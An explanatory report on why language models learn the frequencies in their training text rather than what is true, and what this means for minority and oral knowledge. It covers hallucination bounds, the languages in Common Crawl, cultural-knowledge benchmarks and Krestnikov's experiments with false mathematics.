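# Why language models cannot reliably tell correct from incorrect content, and what that means for minority knowledge

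## How language models learn from text, and what minority knowledge is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and it can produce answers, summaries and stories by choosing one continuation after another. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. These models learn most of what they can state about the world from a corpus, a very large body of text, much of it taken from the web. Their builders do not enter facts by hand. The quality of an answer therefore depends on what people have written about the subject, who wrote it, and how often others repeated it. This causes particular trouble for communities that outsiders have written more about than their own members have.

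### Predicting the next token

The first stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each position in a document the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. The training program then looks up the token that does follow and computes a penalty, the next-token loss:

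loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.1 it is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process. Meta's Llama 3.1 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026).

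The losses over a document add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Pretraining therefore minimises the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a text drawn from the corpus distribution p and p̂(x) is the model's probability for it. This average is lowest when p̂ equals p, that is, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

### Ninety documents against ten

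In an invented example, the people of a village tie strips of cloth to a tree every spring, and 100 documents in a corpus explain why. Ninety are by visitors, who write that the villagers tie the cloth to bring rain, and ten are by the villagers, who write that they tie it to remember the dead. What probability q should a model give to "bring rain" after the words "they tie the cloth to"?

Each visitor's document pushes q up in proportion to the model's remaining error, 1 − q, and each villager's document pushes q down in proportion to q. Training settles where the pushes cancel, at 90 × (1 − q) = 10 × q, which gives q = 0.9. The ideal predictor therefore assigns 90% to rain and 10% to the dead. This is called frequency matching, because the predictor gives each competing answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training text.

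The average loss at that point is 0.325, the minimum for any value of q. A model that gave rain 99% would average 0.47 because of its high loss on the ten villagers' documents. A model that gave 90% to the villagers' answer, the dead, and 10% to rain would average 2.08, more than six times the minimum.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on the real reason for the custom, so the best available answer is 90/10 whether the visitors are right or misunderstood what they saw. Ninety pages that each paraphrase one traveller's book also count as much as ninety independent inquiries, so a dominant source (a source, or a group of sources that agree, supplying most of the text on a subject) can determine the result.

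A truth signal is anything in training that rewards a model for a statement being true, rather than common or well written. It could be a label on each document, a program that checks sums, or a rater with first-hand knowledge of the subject. The next-token loss depends only on the text and the probability the model assigns to it, and neither indicates whether the text is true. Krestnikov (2026) summarizes the result of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* as "models compress text, not reality" and describes the training objective as having no prior toward truth.

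The example needs two qualifications. First, the model's probabilities depend on everything that comes before the blank, so 90/10 is an average over many openings. If the villagers' documents all begin with the name of the village newsletter, the ideal predictor will assign a higher probability to remembrance after that opening and to rain after the opening of a travel guide. Second, no real model reaches the ideal. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data, so real models generalise from the data they have.

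Small experiments show something close to frequency matching. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), researchers gave four small models further training on conflicting answers to the same questions, then measured the probability of each answer across 1,000 such conflicts. The models split the probability almost evenly between the two answers instead of settling on one. The averages were 0.43 and 0.41 for GPT-2 XL, and they were also within about 0.02 of each other for the Llama, OPT and Qwen models. When the training text contained no conflict, the right answer's probability was between 0.60 and 0.66.

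Frequency matching can still favour the truth by accident, because most writers get some facts right, such as the capital of France. Errors also often scatter, as Krestnikov points out: if half the documents give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among N different mistakes, a frequency-matching model gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5/N to each mistake. With five mistakes, the correct answer gets 50% and each mistake gets 10%. The villagers don't get this advantage, because the visitors all make the same mistake.

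After pretraining, developers adjust the model in a stage called post-training, using examples, ratings or automatic checks of its answers. Some of these methods reward correct answers, so they can provide a signal about truth that pretraining lacks.

Researchers dispute whether the lack of a truth signal in the loss means that a model cannot distinguish true from false. Keeping track of what is true may help a model predict human writing, because writers often keep track of it too. Kalai and colleagues, who argue that pretraining produces errors, also cite findings that models' internal activations carry information about factual accuracy. Similar wording is also used for a different failure, which adds to the confusion. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, a paper by Suzgun and others covered by Nature Asia (2025), tested whether models would acknowledge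 that a user holds a belief. Models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, were on average 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, because they corrected the user instead. That is a real fault, but a model that corrects a false belief has evidently distinguished it from a true one.

### What counts as minority knowledge

In this report, minority knowledge is what a community knows about itself and its world when its own accounts make up a small share of the written record. The community itself may be large. According to the Aeon essay *Holes in the web*, more than 86 million people speak Tamil, yet Tamil makes up 0.04% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers widely use to train language models.

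The definition does not make the community right about everything. The essay opens with the author's father, who put off surgery for a tumour on his tongue, took a herbal preparation from a practitioner of Siddha, a traditional medicine of southern India, and saw the tumour disappear. The author finds it hard to believe that the herbs did it, and one recovery cannot show that they did. Siddha practitioners are the best authority on what they prescribe and why. Whether the prescription shrinks tumours is a medical question that anyone can test. A model could get either of these wrong, but the community's word comes close to settling only the first.

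Some of this knowledge was never written down, so no change to the loss function can recover it. An Aeon essay describes the Neeruganti, who for centuries ran the linked lakes that supplied Bengaluru with water, shared out the flow and advised farmers on what to plant. Restoration projects now turn to Neeruganti elders, whose knowledge exists only in speech and in their own language. An architect in the essay could not learn how to make a kind of limestone brick because the last artisan who knew had died. A study that the essay cites covered 12,495 uses of medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, and found that more than 75% of them were unique to one local language.

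Other knowledge is missing because its holders want it to be. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) notes that Indigenous communities deliberately keep some knowledge private. Custom may reserve a song or the location of a site for particular people, in which case the community would not want a model to be able to reproduce it. Counting every missing fact as a defect would misclassify such cases.

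The hardest part of the definition is the phrase "its own accounts", because people within a community disagree. Six of the ten villagers might write about the dead, while four from another family say that the cloth marks a marriage between two clans. Frequency matching would then give the insiders' versions 6% and 4%, against 90% for rain. Disagreement lowers the probability of each insider version, just as scattered errors lower the probability of each falsehood in Krestnikov's arithmetic, but it doesn't mean the villagers know less. There may be no single correct answer for a model to learn, and a fair model would report both versions and who holds each.

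### Whose text the corpora contain

Nobody has counted what share of training text each community wrote. Language is the usual stand-in, and here the figures are recent. A Common Crawl release from late 2025 was 42.08% English, with Russian a distant second at 6.48%, as San Martín (2025), in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, reports. By July 2026 the English share had slipped to 40.58%, with Persian at 0.70% and Arabic at 0.65%, according to Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*. Set against numbers of speakers, the shares look like this:

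| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's people who speak it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | Wilson and colleagues |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | Wilson and colleagues |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | Wilson and colleagues |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 7.5% | Aeon |

English has more than twice its share of speakers, Arabic about a sixth, Hindi less than a thirtieth.

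These figures are shares of pages in one archive. Pages differ in length, so Mortazavi and colleagues warn against reading the shares as token counts. A small share can also be a lot of text. One Persian corpus alone holds 72.9 billion tokens. The archive's mix of languages may also differ from the web's. *www state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages online, estimates that only about 20% of all web pages are in English, 19% in Chinese and nearly 4% in Hindi. If that estimate is close to correct, much of the imbalance arises during crawling, before any developer processes the data.

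Developers' choices seem to tilt training data further toward English. Most developers do not publish the language mix of their corpora, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated it by having openly available models generate 100,000 passages each without a prompt and identifying the language of each passage. English made up 43% of the paper's Common Crawl sample, compared with an estimated 92% of the training data for Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Most of the rest of Qwen 3's data was estimated to be Chinese. The method is indirect, but for Llama 2, whose developer did publish the mix, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the real one.

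The same researchers found that scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of computation developers used to train on Japanese text, whereas scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions rose with total training computation in any language. They tested models of modest size and only one target language, but their results suggest that training a larger model on the same mix of text will improve its mathematics more reliably than its cultural knowledge.

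A page's language is only a rough guide to who wrote it. Many Cree and Māori writers publish in English, and an English page about the village with the cloth tree could come from a villager or a tour operator. San Martín cites a 2021 estimate that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of one widely used, filtered version of Common Crawl, followed by India at 3.4%, but a server's location doesn't identify the writer either.

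### Four different failures

When a model gives a poor answer about a community, at least four different things may have happened, and they call for different repairs.

The fact may be absent from the corpus, for example if no villager ever wrote about the tree and no visitor asked. A model will usually produce a plausible but false reason anyway, which researchers call a hallucination. Rare facts are also at risk, even when every document in the corpus is accurate. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance falls non-linearly as a fact becomes rarer in the training text. More text would help here, provided that the community wants it to exist.

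The corpus may be wrong, as in the first version of the village example, where ninety visitors were mistaken. Kalai and colleagues classify such cases as "garbage in, garbage out". Pretraining has worked as designed, and further training on the same documents only makes the model reproduce the mistake more exactly. Fixing the mistake requires changing the documents or the weight they are given in training.

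The model may have learned a fact but not output it. After pretraining, the model still assigns a 10% probability to remembrance of the dead. A system that always returns the most likely answer will never mention it, and models tend to give majority answers even more often than those answers appear in the text. But a question that quotes the villagers' newsletter, or offers both reasons as options, might elicit the minority account. In that case, adding documents would make little sense, because the model has already learned the fact.

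The model may also give one group's valid answer to everyone. Many villages tie cloth to trees, each for its own reasons. If a model explains them all by the customs of the most written-about village, its explanation may be true only of that village. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, and they found a similar problem. The stories had local scenery, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but the great majority shared a plot in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. There were exceptions, such as Indian stories in which the heroine leaves her village to study, though in many of those she comes back. A test that marked each story true or false would have missed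 this sameness, because no single story was false.

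## Why models get rare facts wrong even when trained on accurate text

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would hallucinate even if every sentence in its corpus were true. They also link the error rate on facts that follow no pattern to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, which anyone with access to the corpus could measure.

The proof applies only to models whose probabilities fit the training text in the way that pretraining encourages. Those models make errors, but other models can avoid them. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that recites documents at random from an accurate corpus.

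### From writing statements to judging them

Every plausible string a model might produce, excluding gibberish, belongs to either V, the set of valid strings, or E, the set of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a string in E. The training text contains only strings from V.

Kalai and colleagues then set up a different task, which they call "Is-It-Valid". A classifier receives a string and must label it valid or an error. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can do this job without further training: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and label it an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability that each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over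 the errors. The share of test strings that this classifier labels wrongly is err_iiv. For every model,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 is easiest to see with a false string that the model rates above the threshold. That string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share.

The classifier can also wrongly reject a true string that the model rates below the threshold. Suppose such strings make up 30% of the training text. If the model's probabilities fit the text, it also gives about 30% of its probability to strings below the threshold, true and false together. The true ones can receive at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. This is very little, so almost all of the 30% goes to falsehoods. The term δ covers any mismatch between the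 model's share and the text's.

Suppose a creek's name has 100 plausible meanings, one right and 99 wrong. A model that has seen no evidence about which is right gives each a probability of 0.01. This is slightly below the threshold of 1/99, so the classifier rejects all 100. It is right about the 99 false meanings but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/99, or 0.9899, and the model's actual error rate is 0.99.

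Models avoid other errors, such as misspellings, because spelling has patterns that a classifier can learn, which makes err_iiv small.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

If A is the set of strings whose probability under the model is above the threshold, δ is the difference between how often the model generates strings in A and how often they occur in the training text, |p̂(A) − p(A)|. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the property a weather forecaster has if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. It doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

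δ shrinks because training minimizes the loss. Suppose strings in A make up 80% of the training text but only 70% of what the model generates. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the average loss with respect to s is p̂(A) − p(A), here −0.1, so a slight increase in s lowers the loss. The size of this slope is δ, which is zero only when the two shares are equal. This argument applies only if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and training comes close to a minimum.

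OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. This is some direct evidence that pretrained models are calibrated, though it only covers calibration over the answer letters A to D. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, warn that calibration over whole statements may be intractable to measure, because there are many ways to word each fact.

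### Facts that appear exactly once

If a fact follows no pattern and the corpus doesn't contain it, no classifier can do better than chance on it. A method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how often such facts come up. The method compares each document in a collection of N with the others. If a document's fact appears in none of them, that document would have brought something new to the rest of the collection. The share of such documents is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. This share, the Good–Turing estimate, approximates the chance that the next document will contain a fact missing from the collection.

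Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to language models and showed that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least close to the once-seen share if falsehoods far outnumber facts and no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than another. The result is sensitive to such assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that unless unseen statements are also equally likely to appear in text, the error term grows with the corpus until the bound no longer constrains the hallucination rate.

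The 2023 version left out questions and admissions of ignorance. The theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025 includes both, and it holds under these conditions:

- The training data are N independent samples, each a question with a response, and users' questions later come from the same distribution.
- Each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a list of possible answers and independently of the answers to all other questions.
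- There is only one way to write each answer.
- A response in the training data is either the correct answer or "I don't know".

Let sr be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. Then with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays |E| is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. If 20% of the birthday facts in a very large corpus appear once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem also has an upper half: some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about sr, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

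In the proof, the best calibrated model memorises every answer in the data, including those that appear only once, and errs only on questions that the data never answer. The number of once-seen facts only indicates how many facts are unseen, so the result does not imply that models get once-seen facts wrong.

Real models also struggle with facts they have seen a few times. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) reports that accuracy on trivia questions rose with the number of pretraining documents relevant to each question. This limit in how real models learn adds to the errors the theorem describes.

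The theorem's prediction has held up in simulations. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with that share, starting near zero. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple counts over a corpus can therefore be used to estimate a model's hallucination rate if the model is calibrated well enough.

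### A valley's place names

Suppose that a corpus contains 400 explanations of the names of a valley's fields, creeks and rocks, all of them correct. Of these, 280 concern well-known places that several writers discuss. The other 120 each concern a different place that is explained nowhere else in the corpus. The once-seen share is 120/400, or 30%. By the Good–Turing estimate, there is a 30% chance that the next explanation anyone writes will concern a place that the corpus doesn't cover.

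If people ask about places in the same proportions, a calibrated model that always answers will guess on about 30% of questions. With 50 plausible meanings per name, one guess in 50 is right by luck, so the expected error rate is 29.4%. The model makes these errors about places that nobody has written about. If an elder's published interview explains the name of a rock, the model may well have learned it, but it will invent a meaning for the name of a nearby creek that no published source describes.

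The valley is too small for the theorem to guarantee anything useful, though. With N at 400, the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 3.5, so the theorem only guarantees an error rate of at least minus three, which is true of any model. The term falls to 0.12 at a million samples and to 0.015 at a hundred million, so the theorem may give a real guarantee for all the world's obituaries. For one community it gives only a reasonable expectation, because the Good–Turing estimate is right on average even in small samples but can be far off in any single case.

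The estimate fails most obviously when the samples aren't independent. If all 120 rare names come from one complete survey of the valley, nothing is left to guess, but the once-seen share is still 30%. The estimate can also be too low, because the people asking questions may have different interests from the text's writers. Visitors write about the waterfall, but a villager's grandchild may ask about the field behind the house, and the model's error rate on the grandchild's questions will be higher than 30%.

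### Minority facts that fit the theorem, and others that don't

The argument applies best to facts that nothing else predicts, such as the accident a rock is named after, the family that holds the right to a song, or the date a village elder died. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give obituaries and town meeting notes as typical sources of facts recorded once.

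Much of what a community knows is more regular than that. If names in the valley combine a word for a landform with a word for an animal, a model that has learned both vocabularies can work out a name it has never seen. It can work out plurals, number words, kinship terms and the date of a festival set by the moon in the same way. Partial patterns help too. Kalai and Vempala note that models may hallucinate less about what "predictable eaters" have for lunch, because their habits can be learned. In a valley where most creeks are named after fish, a model could narrow the options for a creek's name. Once only two wrong answers remain, the term 2/|E| equals 1 and the bound disappears.

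The bound also doesn't apply to frequently repeated facts, such as the name of a country's capital, but a model can still get them wrong. Authors list their publications in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

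Disputed knowledge, such as a name that two families explain differently, fits badly, because the theorem requires a single correct answer.

The theorem also doesn't account for knowledge that people share only by speaking. The Good–Turing estimate concerns what further documents would reveal, so it leaves out names that nobody will ever write down. If a corpus explains the same ten names forty times each, its once-seen share is zero, even if the elders know a thousand others. For a mainly oral community, a low once-seen share may just mean that outsiders keep writing about the same few things.

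### Could a model abstain or memorise instead?

A model could avoid hallucinating by keeping to what it has seen and otherwise admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. They list the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions. Their result, however, concerns models that are still calibrated, as models tend to be after pretraining.

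In the valley example, a model that only recites the 400 recorded explanations makes no errors. All of its output comes from the recorded places, compared with only about 70% of what people write about the valley, so its δ is about 0.30. Subtracting that from the once-seen share of 0.30 gives a bound of zero, which is consistent with a model that makes no errors. But the model gives zero probability to any new, true explanation, so its loss on one is infinite. Pretraining therefore pushes a model away from this solution.

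Adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus doesn't solve the problem either, since the theorem already allows for them. If 10% of the texts that mention a name say its meaning is unknown, the calibrated model in the proof answers "I don't know" 10% of the time, whether or not it has seen that name explained. This rate reflects how often writers were uncertain and contains no information about the gaps in the model's own training.

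Reducing errors therefore means giving up some calibration. When Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of their corpus, calibration got worse and hallucination fell by half in some cases.

Kalai and colleagues tested abstention on four leading models of 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and correct ones from 71% to 61%. Most tests count only correct answers, so abstaining would lower both models' scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading rewards guessing.

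Abstention would spare the valley some invented meanings. It wouldn't supply the real ones.

### Measurements of everyday cultural knowledge

Nobody has counted the facts about real communities that appear only once in training text and compared that count with a model's errors. The closest evidence comes from tests of everyday knowledge, much of which people don't bother to write down. The largest such test is BLEnD, released in 2024. *SDUs DAISY* (2026) reports that it has 52,600 question–answer pairs covering 16 countries and 13 languages. Native speakers wrote questions about food, family, work, school, sport and holidays, such as when people in a region usually have dinner.

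Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended BLEnD to more than 30 pairings of language and region and invited teams to enter their systems. For each new pairing, at least five people who had spent half their lives in the region answered the questions without search engines or language models. In the short-answer track, a response had to match theirs exactly, after software had evened out differences such as accents and word endings. The organisers also ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt, and it scored as follows:

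| Region | Asked in a local language (% correct) | Asked in English (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 80.8 (Mandarin) | 85.2 |
| France | 78.6 (French) | 67.4 |
| Japan | 66.4 (Japanese) | 54.0 |
| Ireland | 41.0 (Irish) | 60.0 |
| Basque Country | 46.0 (Basque) | 53.6 |
| Sri Lanka | 38.6 (Tamil) | 47.4 |
| Morocco | 31.2 (Arabic) | 43.4 |

The English column is more informative because every question is in the same language. Scores still range from 85.2 for Singapore to 43.4 for Morocco, so the model's Arabic can't fully explain its difficulty with questions about Moroccan life. The Tamil scores show a similar gap, with GPT-4.1 scoring 65.2 on questions about Singapore and 38.6 on questions about Sri Lanka. Language also matters, since asking about Ireland in English instead of Irish added 19 points. This suggests that the model had learned many facts that it failed to produce in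 Irish.

Some of the gap between languages comes from the scoring. In one study, human graders scored a system's Persian answers 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did.

The top-ranked team gave a newer model, GPT-5.2, passages retrieved from a collection of regional knowledge and averaged 59.5 on the new questions, the same as GPT-4.1 alone. It scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4.1 in Basque and 14 lower in Singaporean Tamil. On the questions public since 2024, the same team scored between 93 and 100 in nearly every region. The organisers think it plausible that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on those questions. If so, the scores on the older questions show how well models memorise answers in their training data and are little evidence of cultural knowledge.

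Multiple-choice scores were much higher. With four options to choose from, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 overall and 84.9 for Morocco. The options came from different countries, so a model could often answer correctly by ruling out foreign customs. There were also only three wrong answers instead of dozens, so even a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it, because GPT-4.1 has been post-trained, many everyday facts follow patterns, and a question can have several acceptable answers. The benchmark also measures what is common in a country or region. In the multiple-choice track, the correct option is the one most local annotators chose, so an answer that accurately gives one village's unusual dinner hour would be marked wrong.

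A smaller study helps distinguish the effect of a rare fact from that of a rare language. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (Berman, Kansal and Liu, 2025) tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 54 school questions, such as what causes the tides, in 12 languages, including Māori and Nepali. These facts are common in the corpus as a whole. Bilingual readers of four of the languages checked how many of the expected key terms each answer contained. The larger model's answers contained 97% of the terms in English, 87% in Persian, 77% in Hindi and 69% in Hebrew. The smaller model's answers contained 94% in English but only 27% in Hebrew.

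Across the 12 languages, answers tended to contain more of the expected terms when the language had more speakers, with a correlation of 0.46 for the larger model. An answer can lack expected terms because it is short as well as because it is wrong, and the larger model's Persian answers contained no more errors than its English ones. Persian also scored higher than Hindi despite having about a third as many speakers. The amount of written text may explain the scores better than the number of speakers, since Persian has more than three times Hindi's share of pages in Common Crawl, according to figures from Mortazavi and colleagues and from Aeon.

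## An experiment with correct and consistently false mathematics

Models also get well-documented subjects wrong. Hundreds of documents may address the same question, and most of them may answer it incorrectly. Krestnikov built artificial corpora to test what a model learns from such text, and whether it matters if the false documents all make the same mistake. The corpora covered mathematics, where a program can check every solution and list the possible errors.

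### One problem, two solutions

Krestnikov trained models from scratch, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. Their training text consisted only of worked problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marked which was which.

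In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contains a random error, a plausible slip at one step. In the other, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type follow the same false rule. For the problem 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, the solutions might look like this:

| Solution | First step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 15 |
| Random error | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 11 |
| False rule: a(b + c) = ab + c | 6x + 5 − 4x | 2x + 5 |

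A pupil who had learned the false rule could predict the wrong answer to the next problem of this type, which would be impossible if the errors were random.

### Why the usual test overstates the preference for truth

Krestnikov's main measure is the share of probability that a model gives to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P of all wrong solutions the error generator could have written]

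Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct solution a 50% share of the probability, however many different wrong solutions there are. This is the null value, expected if the model has no preference either way. A share reliably above 50% means that something other than frequency favours the correct solution.

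The usual, simpler test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one and counts how often the correct one has the higher probability. But when errors are scattered, as in the earlier case of five mistakes at 10% each, a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct solution a higher probability than any one mistake. It then gets a perfect score despite having no preference for truth. A consistent false rule produces only one wrong solution to each problem, so the pairwise test doesn't have this flaw in that case.

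### Random errors compared with one false rule

In the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors, the correct solution had a share of 59.0%, nine points above the null. Its share was 77.6% when measured against only one sampled error, and it had the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. The pairwise figures therefore overstate the preference for the correct solution by a factor of three to four.

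The models showed no preference for correct mathematics over the consistent false rule. The correct solution's share was 48.8%. The wrong solutions had a slight advantage because they were about half a character shorter on average. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the correct solution's share was 49.3%.

In a second corpus, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The results at this size were almost the same, with 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against the false rule.

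Results for smaller models are harder to interpret because a weak model spreads some probability over many plausible answers, and the measure counts all of it against the correct one. When Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no errors, the share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On the main corpus with random errors, the three smaller sizes had shares of 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%, which are therefore not clear evidence of a preference for errors. The second corpus showed a preference for correct answers from 12 million parameters upwards, so 86 million is the only one of the four sizes at which both corpora show the effect.

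Krestnikov also had the models solve 500 problems themselves, always choosing the most likely next character. At 86 million parameters, the models trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. The gap was widest in factoring (70.4% against 38.3%). Some of the gap may again arise because random errors split probability among many wrong answers, so the correct solution can be the most likely single answer without holding any extra probability. This would make no difference to a user who sees only the top answer.

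### When errors outnumber correct solutions

The effect of having more false solutions than correct ones depends on whether the errors agree. Using the smallest model, Krestnikov varied the proportion of solutions in the second corpus that followed the consistent false rule. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, they had the higher probability in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% at 70 to 30 and 90% at 80 to 20. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false rule 60% of the probability at 60 to 40, which would put it ahead in every pair. These results therefore don't mean that the false rule had an advantage beyond its numbers.

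Random errors had less effect. In another experiment, an 86-million-parameter model saw four different random errors for every correct solution. If the model had matched these frequencies, the correct solution would have had a 20% share. Its actual share was 36.1%, or 31.4% on problems where length favored neither correct nor incorrect solutions. These figures come from only two training runs.

### Errors that differ but follow a pattern

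Real mistakes are often neither random nor identical. Krestnikov tested a case in between, using models with the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 and up to 3.08 billion parameters. For a product such as 7 × 13, a wrong answer is the right one plus an offset. In the random condition, the offset is random. In the "learnable" condition, a fixed table of ten entries gives the offset for the last digit of one of the numbers. If the table pairs the digit 3 with an offset of 4, the wrong answer to 7 × 13 is 95 instead of 91. The wrong answers still vary from problem to problem, but a model can learn to predict them.

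The correct answer's share on new problems, with lengths matched, was as follows:

| How the corpus produced wrong answers | 418M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 56.8% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Offset set by one digit | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers | 97.9% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

Making the errors predictable removed the correct answer's advantage and reduced its share to below 50%. The share rose to between 47.6% and 49.2% when the offset depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn.

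In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still held about 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the table selects, so it would be too strong to say that the models came to prefer the false answers. The rest of the missing probability went to other wrong answers, so the models may just have become less confident in the correct one. Krestnikov could not separate the two explanations. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, so the models trained on them may not have been equally good at the arithmetic.

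### The same swap throughout Wikipedia text

To test ordinary prose, Krestnikov replaced the names of people, places and other entities in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the consistent condition, each name always became the same other name, so every mention of Lima might become Oslo. Half the training text was original and half altered.

On 2,000 new paragraphs, models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters gave the original version the higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not favor the truth over the consistent swap. With random replacements, the original was more probable in about 70% of pairs, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this. A paragraph typically had eight names to replace, each with many possible substitutes, so frequency matching alone would make the original more probable nearly every time. The altered paragraphs were also about 28 characters longer in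 both conditions, and too few pairs had equal lengths to correct for this.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, published in March 2026, gave a more ambitious explanation. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and a set of unrelated errors takes more space to describe than one compact rule. Krestnikov argued that models therefore prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. As evidence, he reported that models preferred the correct solution in 46.6% of pairs against one false rule and in 88.3% against a random mixture of ten such rules.

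The share measure contradicted this result. As the number of false rules rose from one to ten, the correct solution's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Adding rules had increased the number of possible wrong answers, and the model's uncertainty among them had looked like a preference for truth in the pairwise test. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and two others: that consistent errors do better than chance, which turned out to be an effect of length, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

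One result doesn't fit the revised account either. In separate experiments, Krestnikov varied how many constants a false rule contained. With the simplest rule, which had a single constant, the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller models. The rule was consistent, so the share should have been about 50%. It is unclear why this rule lost probability and the others did not.

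The main finding is that, in these corpora, whatever led the models to disfavor random errors did not lead them to disfavor consistently false mathematics. This finding is narrow. All the models were small by current standards, the billion-parameter ones saw less than half of their corpus, and only once, and nearly all the evidence comes from one family of mathematical texts. Krestnikov makes no claim about deployed systems.

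### One false fact in a much larger model

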